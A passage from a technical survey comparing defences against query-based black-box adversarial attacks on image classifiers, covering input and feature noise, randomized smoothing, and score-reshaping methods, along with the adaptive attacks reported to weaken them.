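When a service adds noise to the image or to a hidden layer, the effect on the scores depends on the image. Supporters see this as an advantage because the noise in the scores grows and shrinks with the changes the attacker is trying to measure. Noise on the image can also give a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but only if the service classifies many noisy copies of each image and takes a vote.

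### One noisy copy per query

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, study the simplest version. The service adds fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\nu$ to every pixel value of each incoming image, and returns the scores of that one noisy copy. An attacker who wants to compare an image $x$ with a changed image $x+\mu u$ then measures

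$$L(x+\mu u+\nu v_1) - L(x+\nu v_2)$$

where $L$ is the margin, $\mu$ the size of the attacker's step, and $v_1$ and $v_2$ two independent draws of standard Gaussian noise.

According to their analysis, the protection depends on the ratio $\nu/\mu$. For attackers who estimate gradients, they prove that a number of queries proportional to $(\nu/\mu + 0.71)^2$ is enough to bring the attack close to a point where it can make no further progress. By this formula, noise equal to the attacker's step multiplies the query count by about 6, and noise ten times the step multiplies it by about 230. But the theorem gives only an upper limit on the queries needed, so an attacker may need fewer.

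Their result for random search has a similar gap. They show that the noise reverses the sign of a comparison with probability at most $2L_0\nu\sqrt d/|h|$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values, $h$ is the true change in the margin, and $L_0$ is the most the margin can change per unit of distance. A Gaussian step has a length of about $\mu\sqrt d$, so $|h|$ is at most about $L_0\mu\sqrt d$, and the upper bound on the probability is at least about $2\nu/\mu$. Once the noise exceeds half the attacker's step ($\nu > \mu/2$), this bound is above 1 and no longer restricts the probability. In the experiments, however, attacks generally failed more often as $\nu/\mu$ rose.

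### Why the model's slope cancels

A simpler calculation shows what changes when the noise moves from the output to the input. It is a first-order argument, which means that it treats the margin as a straight-line function of the image over short distances. Let $g$ be the gradient of the margin at the current image. Its length $\|g\|$ is the slope in the steepest direction. With input noise, the attacker's comparison becomes approximately

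$$\underbrace{\mu\, g^{\top}u}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\nu\, g^{\top}(v_1-v_2)}_{\text{error}}$$

If $u$ is also standard Gaussian, the signal has standard deviation $\mu\|g\|$ and the error $\sqrt2\,\nu\|g\|$. With output noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on each score, the signal is the same but the error is $2\sigma$. The ratios of signal to error are therefore

$$r_{\text{input}} = \frac{\mu}{\sqrt2\,\nu}, \qquad r_{\text{output}} = \frac{\mu\,\|g\|}{2\sigma}$$

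The slope cancels for input noise, so the ratio is roughly $\mu/\nu$ for any model. For output noise the slope remains, so the defender has to choose $\sigma$ separately for each model.

Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, derive the probability that noise at any chosen layer reverses the attacker's comparison. In terms of the ratio $r$, it is

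$$P(\text{wrong sign}) \approx \frac12 - \frac1\pi\arctan r$$

Suppose the attacker's step is 0.01 and the defender uses noise of 0.01, either on the input or on the scores. The table compares a model with a slope of 1 and a model with a slope of 10:

| Placement | Slope | Wrong comparisons | Typical error in a user's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 30% | 0.01 |
| Input | 10 | 30% | 0.1 |
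| Output | 1 | 35% | 0.014 |
| Output | 10 | 6% | 0.014 |

With input noise, the defender can predict how much the noise will degrade the attacker's comparisons, but not how much it will change the user's scores. With output noise, the reverse is true. The cancellation also has a drawback, because the same input noise changes the scores of the steeper model's users ten times as much.

A defender could measure a model's slope and set the output noise to match, but the slope also varies between images and during an attack, especially when the scores are probabilities. If two classes hold nearly all the probability, the softmax makes the probability margin about 750 times steeper at the boundary between them than at a logit margin of 8. Fixed noise on the probabilities therefore hides the attacker's first steps well but the last ones poorly. With input noise, the ratio of the attacker's signal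 to the noise stays the same throughout the attack.

Feature noise replaces $\sqrt2\,\nu\|g\|$ in the error with $\sqrt2\,\nu\|g_h\|$, where $g_h$ is the gradient of the margin with respect to the hidden layer. The protection therefore depends on the ratio $\|g_h\|/\|g\|$. Nguyen and colleagues measured this ratio before and after moving images one step towards misclassification. The ratio rose in the deeper layers of the image classifier VGG19, so the attacker's comparisons became less reliable as the attack advanced. It rose much less in ResNet-50 and DeiT.

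The argument weakens when the attacker takes large steps, as Square Attack does, because the margin no longer changes linearly. It also doesn't show which placement protects better for the same loss of accuracy.

### Buying more noise with fine-tuning

More noise confuses the attacker more, but it also causes more mistakes on ordinary images. Qin and colleagues reduce this cost by fine-tuning the network on noisy training images, after which the service can raise the noise from 0.02 to 0.05. They tested untargeted attacks with a budget of 10,000 queries and a limit of 0.05 on the change to each pixel value. For each attack they used whichever step size, and whichever number of repeated queries, worked best for the attacker. The table converts their failure rates to success rates:

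| Defence | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | |
| None | 96.6% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Noise 0.02 | 93.6% | 95% | 52% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning, noise 0.05 | 92.4% | 48% | 16% | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 19% | 38% | 50% |
| Adversarial training, noise 0.05 | 87.4% | 16% | 11% | 27% |
| **ImageNet** | | | | |
| None | 74.9% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
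| Noise 0.02 | 73.0% | 76% | 46% | 90% |
| Fine-tuning, noise 0.05 | 71.2% | 58% | 40% | 85% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 28% | 58% | 84% |
| Adversarial training, noise 0.05 | 58.2% | 14% | 19% | 61% |

On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning allows much stronger noise while lowering accuracy by only 1.2 more points. The gains on ImageNet are smaller, and Square Attack still succeeds on 85% of images. Adding noise to an adversarially trained network gives the best protection in every column, but the combination lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet by nearly 17 points.

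Some of the protection comes from the fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network cut the success rate of NES to 59% even without noise at deployment. It was slightly less accurate without noise (91.7%) than with it (92.4%), presumably because it had trained on noisy images. On ImageNet, fine-tuning alone stopped almost no attacks.

### How little noise is enough?

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) proposes the same method with less noise and no fine-tuning. This version, called Small Noise Defense, takes one line of code. Noise of 0.01 lowered the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier from 76.13% to 75.47%. Across six attacks with a budget of 20,000 queries, it cut the average success rate from 87.9% to 10.0%. Noise of 0.001 cut that rate to 29.5%.

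Three of the six attacks use only the model's predicted labels. Noise of 0.01 cut the success rate of one of them, HopSkipJump, from 99.6% to 8.4%. Byun and colleagues say such results occur because these attacks operate mostly near the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, noise of 0.01 changed the label in about 25% of the label-only attacks' queries, but in only 2.1% of queries with ordinary images.

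Qin and colleagues argue that this work overestimates how well small noise defends a model because it overlooks attackers who take longer steps. When both the noise and the step were 0.01, NES succeeded on almost every CIFAR-10 image. By the first-order formula, the noise reverses about 30% of comparisons in that case. An attack that combines many directions in each step can evidently succeed despite these errors, which fits Ilyas and colleagues' earlier finding that a crude gradient is often good enough.

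The attacker can't lengthen the step indefinitely, though. On ImageNet, raising it from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8% and that of Bandit from 5.0% to 25.7%. Byun and colleagues had made the same point, but their main tests did not search for the step length that worked best for the attacker, so the less favourable figures from Qin and colleagues are the safer guide for a defender.

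Input noise, like output noise, is weak against attacks that use substitute models. Byun and colleagues found that input noise could not effectively stop Subspace Attack, which uses gradients from substitute models alongside queries. Combining the noise with adversarial training reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 42.4%.

### Noise on a hidden layer

For their feature noise, Nguyen and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the network's penultimate layers at every query. They compared it with input noise by adjusting both until clean accuracy had fallen by about the same amount. The table gives the accuracy of four ImageNet classifiers after attacks of up to 10,000 queries, with clean accuracy down by roughly 2 points:

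| Classifier | Square, input noise | Square, feature noise | NES, input noise | NES, feature noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 39.8% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 40.6% |
| VGG19 | 17.8% | 22.2% | 11.5% | 28.4% |
| DeiT | 66.0% | 69.0% | 67.1% | 65.3% |
| ViT | 60.9% | 62.9% | 59.2% | 58.1% |

Without noise, no classifier kept more than 0.2% accuracy against Square Attack or 7.3% against NES, so adding noise to either the input or the features helps considerably. Feature noise has only a small advantage over input noise except on VGG19, and against NES, input noise did slightly better on the other three classifiers. The gap on VGG19 was larger still on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under Square Attack was 58.4% with feature noise and 27.1% with input noise.

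The best layer for noise also differs between networks. Nguyen and colleagues describe deeper layers as consistently better, and their results for ViT on CIFAR-10 support this. On VGG19, however, the network kept 68.9% accuracy under Square Attack with noise on layer 8, compared with 55.9% with noise on layer 15. A defender would need to test several layers.

In these figures, an attack counts as successful only if the final image fools the classifier in most of nine repeated queries. This sensibly excludes lucky errors, but an attacker may need only one. When Nguyen and colleagues counted a single wrong answer as a success in a test on ViT, accuracy under Square Attack fell from about 60% to 45% with feature noise, and from 58% to 44% with input noise.

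### A vote with a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses input noise for a different purpose. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many noisy copies of an image and return the label that wins the most votes. Let $p_A$ be the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. They prove that no change to the image of Euclidean length less than

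$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the winning label. Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard Gaussian curve.

Suppose that under noise with standard deviation 0.5, the network classifies 90% of noisy copies of the cat photograph as cats and 10% as dogs. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)=1.28$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)=-1.28$, the radius is $0.25\times2.56$, or about 0.64. An attacker who changes the photograph shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. In the worst case, the boundary between cat and dog is flat and at right angles to this shift. Even then, after a change of length 0.3, the network still classifies at least 75% of the copies as cats, and the vote is tied only at 0.64. The proof assumes nothing about the network, and the guarantee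 holds even if the attacker has the weights.

A radius of 0.64 would cover a change of 163 levels out of 255 to one pixel value, or of 16 levels to each of 100 values. It does not cover the attacks in the earlier tables. Changing all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image by 0.05 gives a change with a total length of 19.4, about 30 times the radius. This is one reason to take seriously the claim in the subtitle of *Position* (2025), "Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security".

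Random Noise Defense also adds Gaussian noise to the image, but it returns a single noisy answer, which has no such guarantee. The theorem is about the label that would win the vote, and one answer is not enough to tell which label that is. To certify a radius, the service must show that $p_A$ exceeds one half. At the 99.9% confidence Cohen and colleagues use, that takes at least ten noisy copies, even if all receive the same label.

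The noise in Random Noise Defense is also too small to certify much. If 100,000 copies with noise of 0.02 all received the same label, the certified radius would be only about 0.08. For useful radii, Cohen and colleagues need noise of 0.25 or more, and they train the network on images with that much noise. Their ImageNet results show the cost in accuracy:

| Noise | Correct without attack | Radius | Correct and certified |
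|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

### The cost of voting

Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image because they ran 100,000 noisy copies through the network. A vote without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the service returned no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker could exploit this rule by pushing an image towards a tie.

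Qin and colleagues add that voting may even help a score-based attacker, because an answer based on many copies is less noisy, which makes the slope easier to measure. This is a reason not to vote if the defender mainly wants to hinder such attackers.

Recent work has reduced the computing cost:

- Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with calculations on the class probabilities. This makes certification nearly ten times cheaper and removes the need to train with noise. They report stronger certified robustness than standard smoothing on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.
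- Park and Joe-Wong (2026), in *RRISE*, train a second network to predict the result of the vote. One pass through it replaces up to 10,000 noisy evaluations, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 points of the sampled version. The saving covers the cost of training after about 100,000 queries.
- *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) presents a cheap substitute for the certificate, so that the service needs the expensive one less often. In return, the service accepts a controlled risk, averaged over inputs, of approving an image that the full certificate would reject.

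The computation required is therefore a weaker objection than in 2019. The loss of accuracy under heavy noise is harder to fix, although training without noise may help.

### Attackers who know about the noise

Researchers have long doubted whether random changes to the input can stop an attacker who expects them. An early defence resized each image at random and padded it with zeros. Its designers dismissed one stronger attack as computationally impossible, but Athalye and colleagues got past the defence by optimising over the random transformations.

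Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, compared several ways of disturbing the input, including Gaussian noise, compression and coarser colours. Against white-box attackers unaware of the defence, all worked about equally well, restoring accuracy to around 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet. Attackers who expected some disturbance did much better, even when they guessed the wrong kind. For example, adversarial images designed to survive Laplace noise reduced the accuracy of a classifier with Gaussian input noise to 23.8%.

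They conclude that such defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attacks unless the network was trained with the disturbance. Noise before every convolutional layer, both in training and at deployment, worked best, while noise in a single layer was ineffective. White-box results for feature noise are partly consistent with this. When Nguyen and colleagues attacked VGG19 with projected gradient descent, feature noise raised its accuracy only from 3.7% to 6.1%, but on ViT it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 26%.

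Training with the noise creates a problem of its own, according to Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*. They argue that random changes to the input protect a network by causing errors, and that the protection fades as the network learns to ignore those changes. To show this, they use a classifier with one input and two classes, whose inputs are Gaussian with means of 1 and −1. The defence adds noise with a mean of 1, which shifts the inputs as well as blurring them. With a noise level of 1 and an attack limit of 0.5, their formulas give:

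| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share surviving the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, with voting | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, where noise helps at first but the gain disappears as retraining and voting restore accuracy. The defence does worse in the third column, where noise never increases the total share of correct answers under attack. Random Noise Defense uses zero-mean noise, so in this example it starts at the third row, with no shift for retraining to correct.

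They found the same trend with real images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, targeted attacks almost always failed against noise of 0.3 or more, but they succeeded much more often after the researchers fine-tuned the network on noisy images.

This result need not conflict with the improvement that Qin and colleagues obtained from fine-tuning, because the two groups studied different attackers. Gao and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and knows the distribution of the noise, and who therefore benefits when the network becomes steadier. An attacker who relies on queries has to measure changes in the scores, and to first order fine-tuning shrinks those changes and the noise together. Qin and colleagues also increased the noise after fine-tuning, whereas Gao and colleagues held it fixed in their comparison. Gao and colleagues accept that random defences hinder attackers with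 few queries, and that smoothing can still certify a decision.

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, question whether the randomness matters at all. They ran smoothing on CIFAR-10 with the same noise patterns for every prediction, which makes the answers repeatable. With about five or more noisy copies per vote, this version resisted white-box attacks as well as the random one did, so the protection came from combining several answers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* similarly concludes that defences rarely benefit from randomness unless they have a principled reason to include it. Disrupting a query-based attacker's measurements is such a reason, but it doesn't apply once the attacker has the model's weights.

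Randomness also helps an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly. If a noisy classifier labels an image correctly with probability $p$, it does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At $p = 0.98$, only 13% of such images would be labelled correctly in all 100 of 100 attempts, even if the attacker never changed the image. Most ordinary images are safer. In a test by Nguyen and colleagues on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 94.0% when they counted an image as wrong if any of 40 noise draws changed its label. Repetition is much more likely to produce an error when the image is already close to the decision boundary.

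Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest that the service could block repeated submissions of the same image, though changing one pixel would again get past a check for exact copies.

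## The case for reshaping the scores while keeping the label

Some researchers agree that a service should defend itself by changing its scores, but think independent Gaussian noise is the wrong change. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out that an attacker without the weights sees only the scores. Changing the image or the network affects the attacker only by changing those scores, so the defender may as well change them directly, after the classifier has chosen its label.

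Noise adds variance, which an attacker can reduce by averaging repeated answers, but Javeri and colleagues argue that averaging does not remove a fixed bias. If the service adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the cat photograph's margin of 0.446, the average of 100 answers has an error of only about 0.001. If the service always reports 0.40 instead, averaging brings the attacker no closer to 0.446.

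A bias helps the defender only if it misleads the attacker about which of two images is better. Subtracting 0.046 from every margin would not hinder the attacker. The distortion has to vary between images so that real improvements look like setbacks, and it must never change the top-scoring class.

### Reversing the slope in intervals

Adversarial Attack on Attackers, or AAA, divides the possible values of the logit margin $L$ into intervals of length $\tau$ and reverses the slope within each one. If $c$ is the midpoint of the interval that contains $L$, the service aims to report the margin

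$$L' = c - \alpha(L-c), \qquad c = \tau\left(\left\lfloor \frac{L}{\tau}\right\rfloor + \frac12\right)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the steepness of the reversed slope. Chen and colleagues use $\tau=6$ and $\alpha=1$. The first interval then runs from 0 to 6, with its midpoint at 3, and the service reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 1 as 5. An attacker who is making steady progress from 5 to 1 sees the margin rise and rejects each step. The reported margin stays between 0 and 6, so the top class keeps its lead.

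The reported margin has to jump between intervals. For example, the service reports a true margin of 6.1 as 11.9, but 5.9 as 0.1. An attacker who crosses this boundary accepts the step and then gets stuck, because further small reductions in the true margin raise the reported one. The attacker can still escape with a single change large enough to alter the label. This fits the results for Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The defended classifier's accuracy was 81.4% after 100 queries and still 80.6% after 2,500. Without the defence, accuracy was 39.4% after 100 queries and 0.1% after 2,500.

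The service also tries to return a sensible confidence. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. To pursue both aims, the service searches for logits $z$ that minimise

$$\big|L(z)-L'\big| + \beta\,\Big|\max_k p_k(z) - p^*\Big|$$

where $p^*$ is a calibrated confidence, obtained by dividing the original logits by a constant, and $\beta$ balances the two aims. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 94.8% and the average calibration error fell from 3.5% to 2.5%.

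The straight-line version has an obvious weakness. If improvements look like setbacks, the attacker can look for setbacks. Chen and colleagues tested an attacker who did this, and accuracy after 100 queries dropped from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore propose a second version, whose formula simplifies to

$$L' = L + \alpha\tau\sin\left(\frac{2\pi L}{\tau}\right)$$

With $\tau=6$ and $\alpha=0.7$, the reported margin rises from 0.19 to 5.81 as the true margin falls from 4.28 to 1.72. Both then fall to zero together. The reported margin stays positive until that point, but 0.19 is close to zero, and with $\alpha=0.75$ the formula would give negative margins for some images.

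Because the curve slopes both ways, an attack that always seeks lower margins doesn't work well, and neither does one that always seeks higher margins. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the sine version kept 78.3% accuracy against the ordinary attack and more than 76% against two adaptive ones. However, these tests stopped after 100 queries, which is few for an attacker who must first work out what the defender is doing.

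### Changing direction when the search stalls

Two groups have since broken the sine version with the same idea. The attacker tries to lower the reported margin until progress stops, then tries to raise it, and keeps alternating. Dashtbani and colleagues call this the Pendulum attack. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 10,000 queries, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took 2,946 queries on average, compared with 115, so the defence still slowed the attacker down.

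Fu and colleagues explain why the tactic works. Each stretch of a smooth curve misleads either an attacker who is going down or one who is going up, but not both. Dashtbani and colleagues therefore went back to randomness, while Fu and colleagues kept a fixed distortion but broke up the curve.

### One random factor for all the classes

Random Logit Scaling multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, drawn afresh for each query:

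$$z' = m z, \qquad m \sim \text{Uniform}(a,b), \qquad 0<a<b$$

After the softmax, the ratio between two classes' probabilities becomes

$$\frac{p'_i}{p'_j} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

If class $i$ had a higher score than class $j$, the original ratio was above 1, and it stays above 1 when raised to any positive power. The method therefore keeps the order of all the classes, including the top label.

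The cat photograph's true probability margin is 0.446, but a factor of 0.5 gives 0.215 and a factor of 5 gives 0.987. An attacker who draws a small factor early may record a margin so low that later improvements cannot beat it. The success rate of Square Attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier fell from 100% to 59.9% with factors between 0.5 and 10, and to 43.1% with factors between 0.5 and 1,000. On ImageNet, the corresponding rates were 59.6% and 48.5%.

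Dashtbani and colleagues also tried Gaussian factors with a mean of 1. A negative factor would reverse the order of the classes, so they set a minimum of 0.2. Square Attack succeeded on 88.5% of images when the standard deviation was 5 and on 49.8% when it was 100. In the same test, it succeeded on 53.0% when the factor was drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 1,000. The spread of the factor seems to matter more than the shape of its distribution.

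Much of the protection at wide ranges probably comes from withholding the scores. If the top two logits differ by 1 and the factor is 500, the second class gets a probability of $e^{-500}$, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero, so the service returns little more than a label. The calibration figures also suggest this. A classifier that was always completely certain would have a calibration error equal to its error rate. At the widest range, the average calibration error was 4.48%, and the classifier mislabels 4.47% of test images.

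Because the factor is random, the attacker can average it. The average does not converge to the true probabilities, but with two classes it rises and falls with the true margin, which is enough for random search. Dashtbani and colleagues gave Square Attack several answers per step:

| Range of factors | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 10 | 40.5% | 55.5% | 74.1% |
| 0.5 to 1,000 | 36.3% | 42.5% | 73.2% |

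These success rates are for CIFAR-10. Dashtbani and colleagues accept that an attacker who collects enough repeated answers can remove the randomness, but note that this takes more queries and makes the attack easier to detect.

They tested their own defence against only one adaptive attack, averaging, which may not be the most dangerous. All the classes share one factor, so the ratios between gaps in the logits do not change. In the cat photograph, the gap between cat and dog is always a third of the gap between cat and ship. A single answer therefore still contains some exact information, unless rounding has removed the smaller probabilities. They did not test the defence against an attacker who uses this information.

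### A broken line

Dashed Line Defense also divides the logit margin into intervals of length $\tau$, but each interval has two branches. If $b$ is the bottom of the interval and $r=L-b$ is the height of the margin above it, the service reports one of

$$L_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)\,r, \qquad L_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h\,r$$

where $h$ is a constant between 0 and 1. On the upper branch the reported margin falls when the true margin falls. On the lower branch it rises. The service cuts each interval into narrow strips and switches branch from one strip to the next.

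The experiments use $\tau=6$, $h=0.3$ and strips 0.12 wide. Suppose the true margin is 2.9, which lies on the upper branch, so the attacker sees 3.83. He then finds an image with a true margin of 2.8, which lies on the lower branch, and correctly accepts it because he sees 0.96. An image at 2.7 is back on the upper branch and shows 3.69, and one at 2.6 is on the lower branch and shows 1.02. Both are closer to changing the label than the image he has, but they look worse because the margins he sees are above 0.96. Every smaller margin in the interval also looks worse, until the label changes.

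An attacker who switches to higher margins escapes the defence only briefly, because the branches then exchange roles. The label does not change because both branches stay within the interval, so a margin between 0 and 6 is reported as a value between 0 and 6.

Fu and colleagues prove a limit on the success of ordinary random search against a version that picks the branch at random. If the margin starts at $\tau$ or more and can change by less than $\epsilon$ in one step, the attack succeeds with probability at most

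$$p^{\left\lfloor(\tau-\epsilon)/\epsilon\right\rfloor}$$

even with unlimited queries, where $p$ is the chance of the upper branch. With $\tau=6$ and $p=\tfrac12$, the limit is about 3% when $\epsilon=1$ but 50% when $\epsilon=3$. The guarantee is therefore weak against attacks that take large steps, like Square Attack.

For actual use, they recommend a fixed version over the random one. With the random version, an attacker could repeat a query until he had seen both possible answers, then follow the larger one, which always moves with the true margin. If the two answers are equally likely, this takes three queries on average (Fu and colleagues say five). The fixed version always gives the same answer to the same query, so repeating it doesn't help the attacker.

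They tested it with Square Attack under four rules for accepting a change. The table shows the accuracy of an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 images that it originally labelled correctly, after up to 2,500 queries:

| Attacker's rule | No defence | AAA, straight line | AAA, sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only improvements | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Accept some setbacks at random | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
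| Accept fewer setbacks over time | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |
| Alternate direction | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |

Alternating direction severely weakens both versions of AAA but barely affects Dashed Line Defense. The worst result for Dashed Line Defense is 60.9%, when the attacker uses a rule from simulated annealing and accepts setbacks less and less often. Two other classifiers showed the same pattern, with worst results of 66.3% and 81.4%.

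These worst cases probably don't show the outcome when both sides play optimally, although Fu and colleagues treat them that way. The annealing rule, which did best against Dashed Line, left the undefended classifier with 58.1% accuracy, even though the scores were exact and the ordinary attack cut accuracy to 1.6%. It is therefore a poor attack in general, and it did about as badly with the defence as without it. The experiment shows that four particular rules fail, but a better-designed attack could do much more damage.

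An attacker who knew the constants in the formula could recover the true margins and ignore the defence. Within an interval, the upper branch covers only values above $b+h\tau$ and the lower branch only values below it, so each reported margin corresponds to a single true margin. This contradicts Fu and colleagues' argument that an attacker cannot tell which branch a reported margin comes from. The straight-line version of AAA has much the same problem, although its calibration step blurs the values slightly. Both methods seem to depend on the service keeping its settings secret.

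### A slope that points elsewhere

AAA and Dashed Line Defense change the margin by a formula that takes no account of the image. Gradient Confusion Defense, the method that Javeri and colleagues propose, uses the network's own gradients to choose the scores. Let $f$ be the true probability margin and $\tilde f$ the margin of the reported probabilities $\tilde p$. The aim is to solve

$$\min_{\tilde p}\ \big\langle \nabla f(x),\,\nabla \tilde f(x)\big\rangle \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_k |p_k-\tilde p_k| \le \xi$$

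The inner product is negative when the reported slope and the true margin's slope are more than 90° apart. An attacker who follows the reported slope downhill then pushes the true margin up. The constraint limits the total change in the probabilities, and $\xi$ is 0.5 in the experiments.

This problem is circular, because the slope of the reported scores depends on the scores the service has yet to choose. Javeri and colleagues simplify it by assuming that the reported logits respond to the image as the true ones do. Let $J$ be the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each logit responds to each pixel value. The most misleading slope with respect to the logits is then

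$$-J^{\top}J\,\nabla_z f$$

The service searches for probabilities whose margin has a slope close to this one. It can do this because, under a softmax, the slope depends only on the probabilities. For example, with top class $i$ and runner-up $j$, the slope of the margin with respect to the top logit is $p_i(1-p_i+p_j)$.

The search occasionally gives the wrong class the highest probability. The service then swaps that probability with the original top class's, so accuracy does not change.

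When Square Attack was limited to 1,000 queries, Gradient Confusion cut its success rate on a CIFAR-10 classifier from 99.4% to 30.7%, compared with 43.4% under the sine version of AAA and 47.3% under Random Logit Scaling. On ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier, Gradient Confusion cut the rate from 97.9% to 33.8%, but AAA cut it further, to 26.7%.

The reported slopes mislead attackers less than the theory assumes. Over 200 queries on each of ten ImageNet images, the average angle between the true and reported slopes ranged from 24.5° to 84.4°, and many angles were near 50°. On CIFAR-10 the average was only 25° to 28°. These angles are below 90°, so the typical inner product is positive, but the argument that the defence slows gradient-estimating attacks relies on a negative one. At 50°, an attacker who follows the reported slope still lowers the true margin at about 64% of the best possible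 rate.

The theory is more useful for random search. For very small steps, an angle of $\theta$ degrees between the slopes leads to a wrong decision with probability $\theta/180$, which is 28% at 50° and about 15% at 27°. Javeri and colleagues argue that these errors accumulate because the angle persists from query to query. The sine version of AAA produces occasional reversals, but its average angle soon settled at 8° to 10°.

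Javeri and colleagues then ran two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16. One averages ten answers and the other is the Pendulum attack. The table gives their success rates:

| Defence | Averaging | Alternating direction |
|---|---|---|
| AAA, sine | 21.9% | 40.5% |
| Random Logit Scaling | 36.2% | 23.6% |
| Gradient Confusion | 24.0% | 30.1% |

Averaging works best against the random defence, and alternating works best against the sine curve. Gradient Confusion has the lowest worst-case success rate under these adaptive attacks, at 30.1%. But the standard Square Attack succeeded against it on 33.8% of images with the same classifier, so both adaptive attacks were weaker than the standard one. Gradient Confusion has no randomness to average away, so repeated queries only use up the budget, and it has no wave-shaped curve for the Pendulum attack to exploit. Its resistance to an attack that targets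 how it works is still unknown.

### Distorted confidence and extra computation

All four methods keep the label and distort only the confidence. Dashed Line Defense can reduce a logit margin of 5.7 to 0.09. With two classes, the user would see 52% confidence instead of 99.7%. Fu and colleagues advise choosing a large $\tau$ only when exact scores matter less.

Javeri and colleagues measured the total change in the probabilities on 1,000 ImageNet images. It averaged 0.28 for AAA, 0.33 for Random Logit Scaling and 0.58 for Gradient Confusion. A change of 0.58 moves 29 percentage points of probability from some classes to others. It also exceeds Gradient Confusion's limit of 0.5, presumably because the service rescales the probabilities after the search and sometimes swaps two of them.

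AAA is the only one of the four designed to improve calibration, and Dashtbani and colleagues confirmed that the sine version does so on CIFAR-10. But the calibration error is an average, so it can be low even when the confidence estimates are poor on the few images that are hard to classify. If AAA turns a true margin of 0.5 into 5.5, the top class out of ten must have a probability of at least 96%. The search for a calibrated confidence can reduce this distortion but not remove it. Dashtbani and colleagues recommend their own method for applications where the label matters more than the confidence.

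The added computation is modest. Random Logit Scaling needs one random number and one multiplication per class, and Dashed Line Defense adjusts a single logit. AAA's 100 optimisation steps raised the time per CIFAR-10 image from 1.02 to 1.16 milliseconds. Gradient Confusion adds about 15% to the running time, even though on ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities. It also needs the network's gradients, so an operator with only query access to a model could not add it.

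### Attacks that do not need the scores

These defences do not move the decision boundary, so they do not remove any adversarial examples. Chen and colleagues say that AAA is not meant for label-only or transfer attacks and does not improve robustness against an attacker who has the model's weights. Dashtbani and colleagues describe their method as a defence mainly against score-based attackers, and Fu and colleagues write that theirs makes no difference against label-only ones.

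Chen and colleagues' own figures support the usual reply, that label-only attacks need too many queries to be practical, only when the attacker must keep his changes small. They ran RamBo, a label-only attack, on an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with 2,500 queries. When the Euclidean length of the change was limited to 1.5, accuracy fell only from 94.8% to 94.1%, but at a limit of 2.5 it fell to 10.4%. With AAA in place, Square Attack, which uses the scores, left accuracy at 63.5% at the same limit of 2.5. AAA hardly ever changes a label, so RamBo should do about as well against the defended classifier, and an attacker allowed changes of that size would do better to ignore the scores.

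Attacks that use substitute models also weaken the protection. After 100 queries, the classifier with AAA was 81.4% accurate under Square Attack but only 50.0% accurate under QueryNet, which trains substitutes on the service's answers.

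## Whether an attacker can average the noise away

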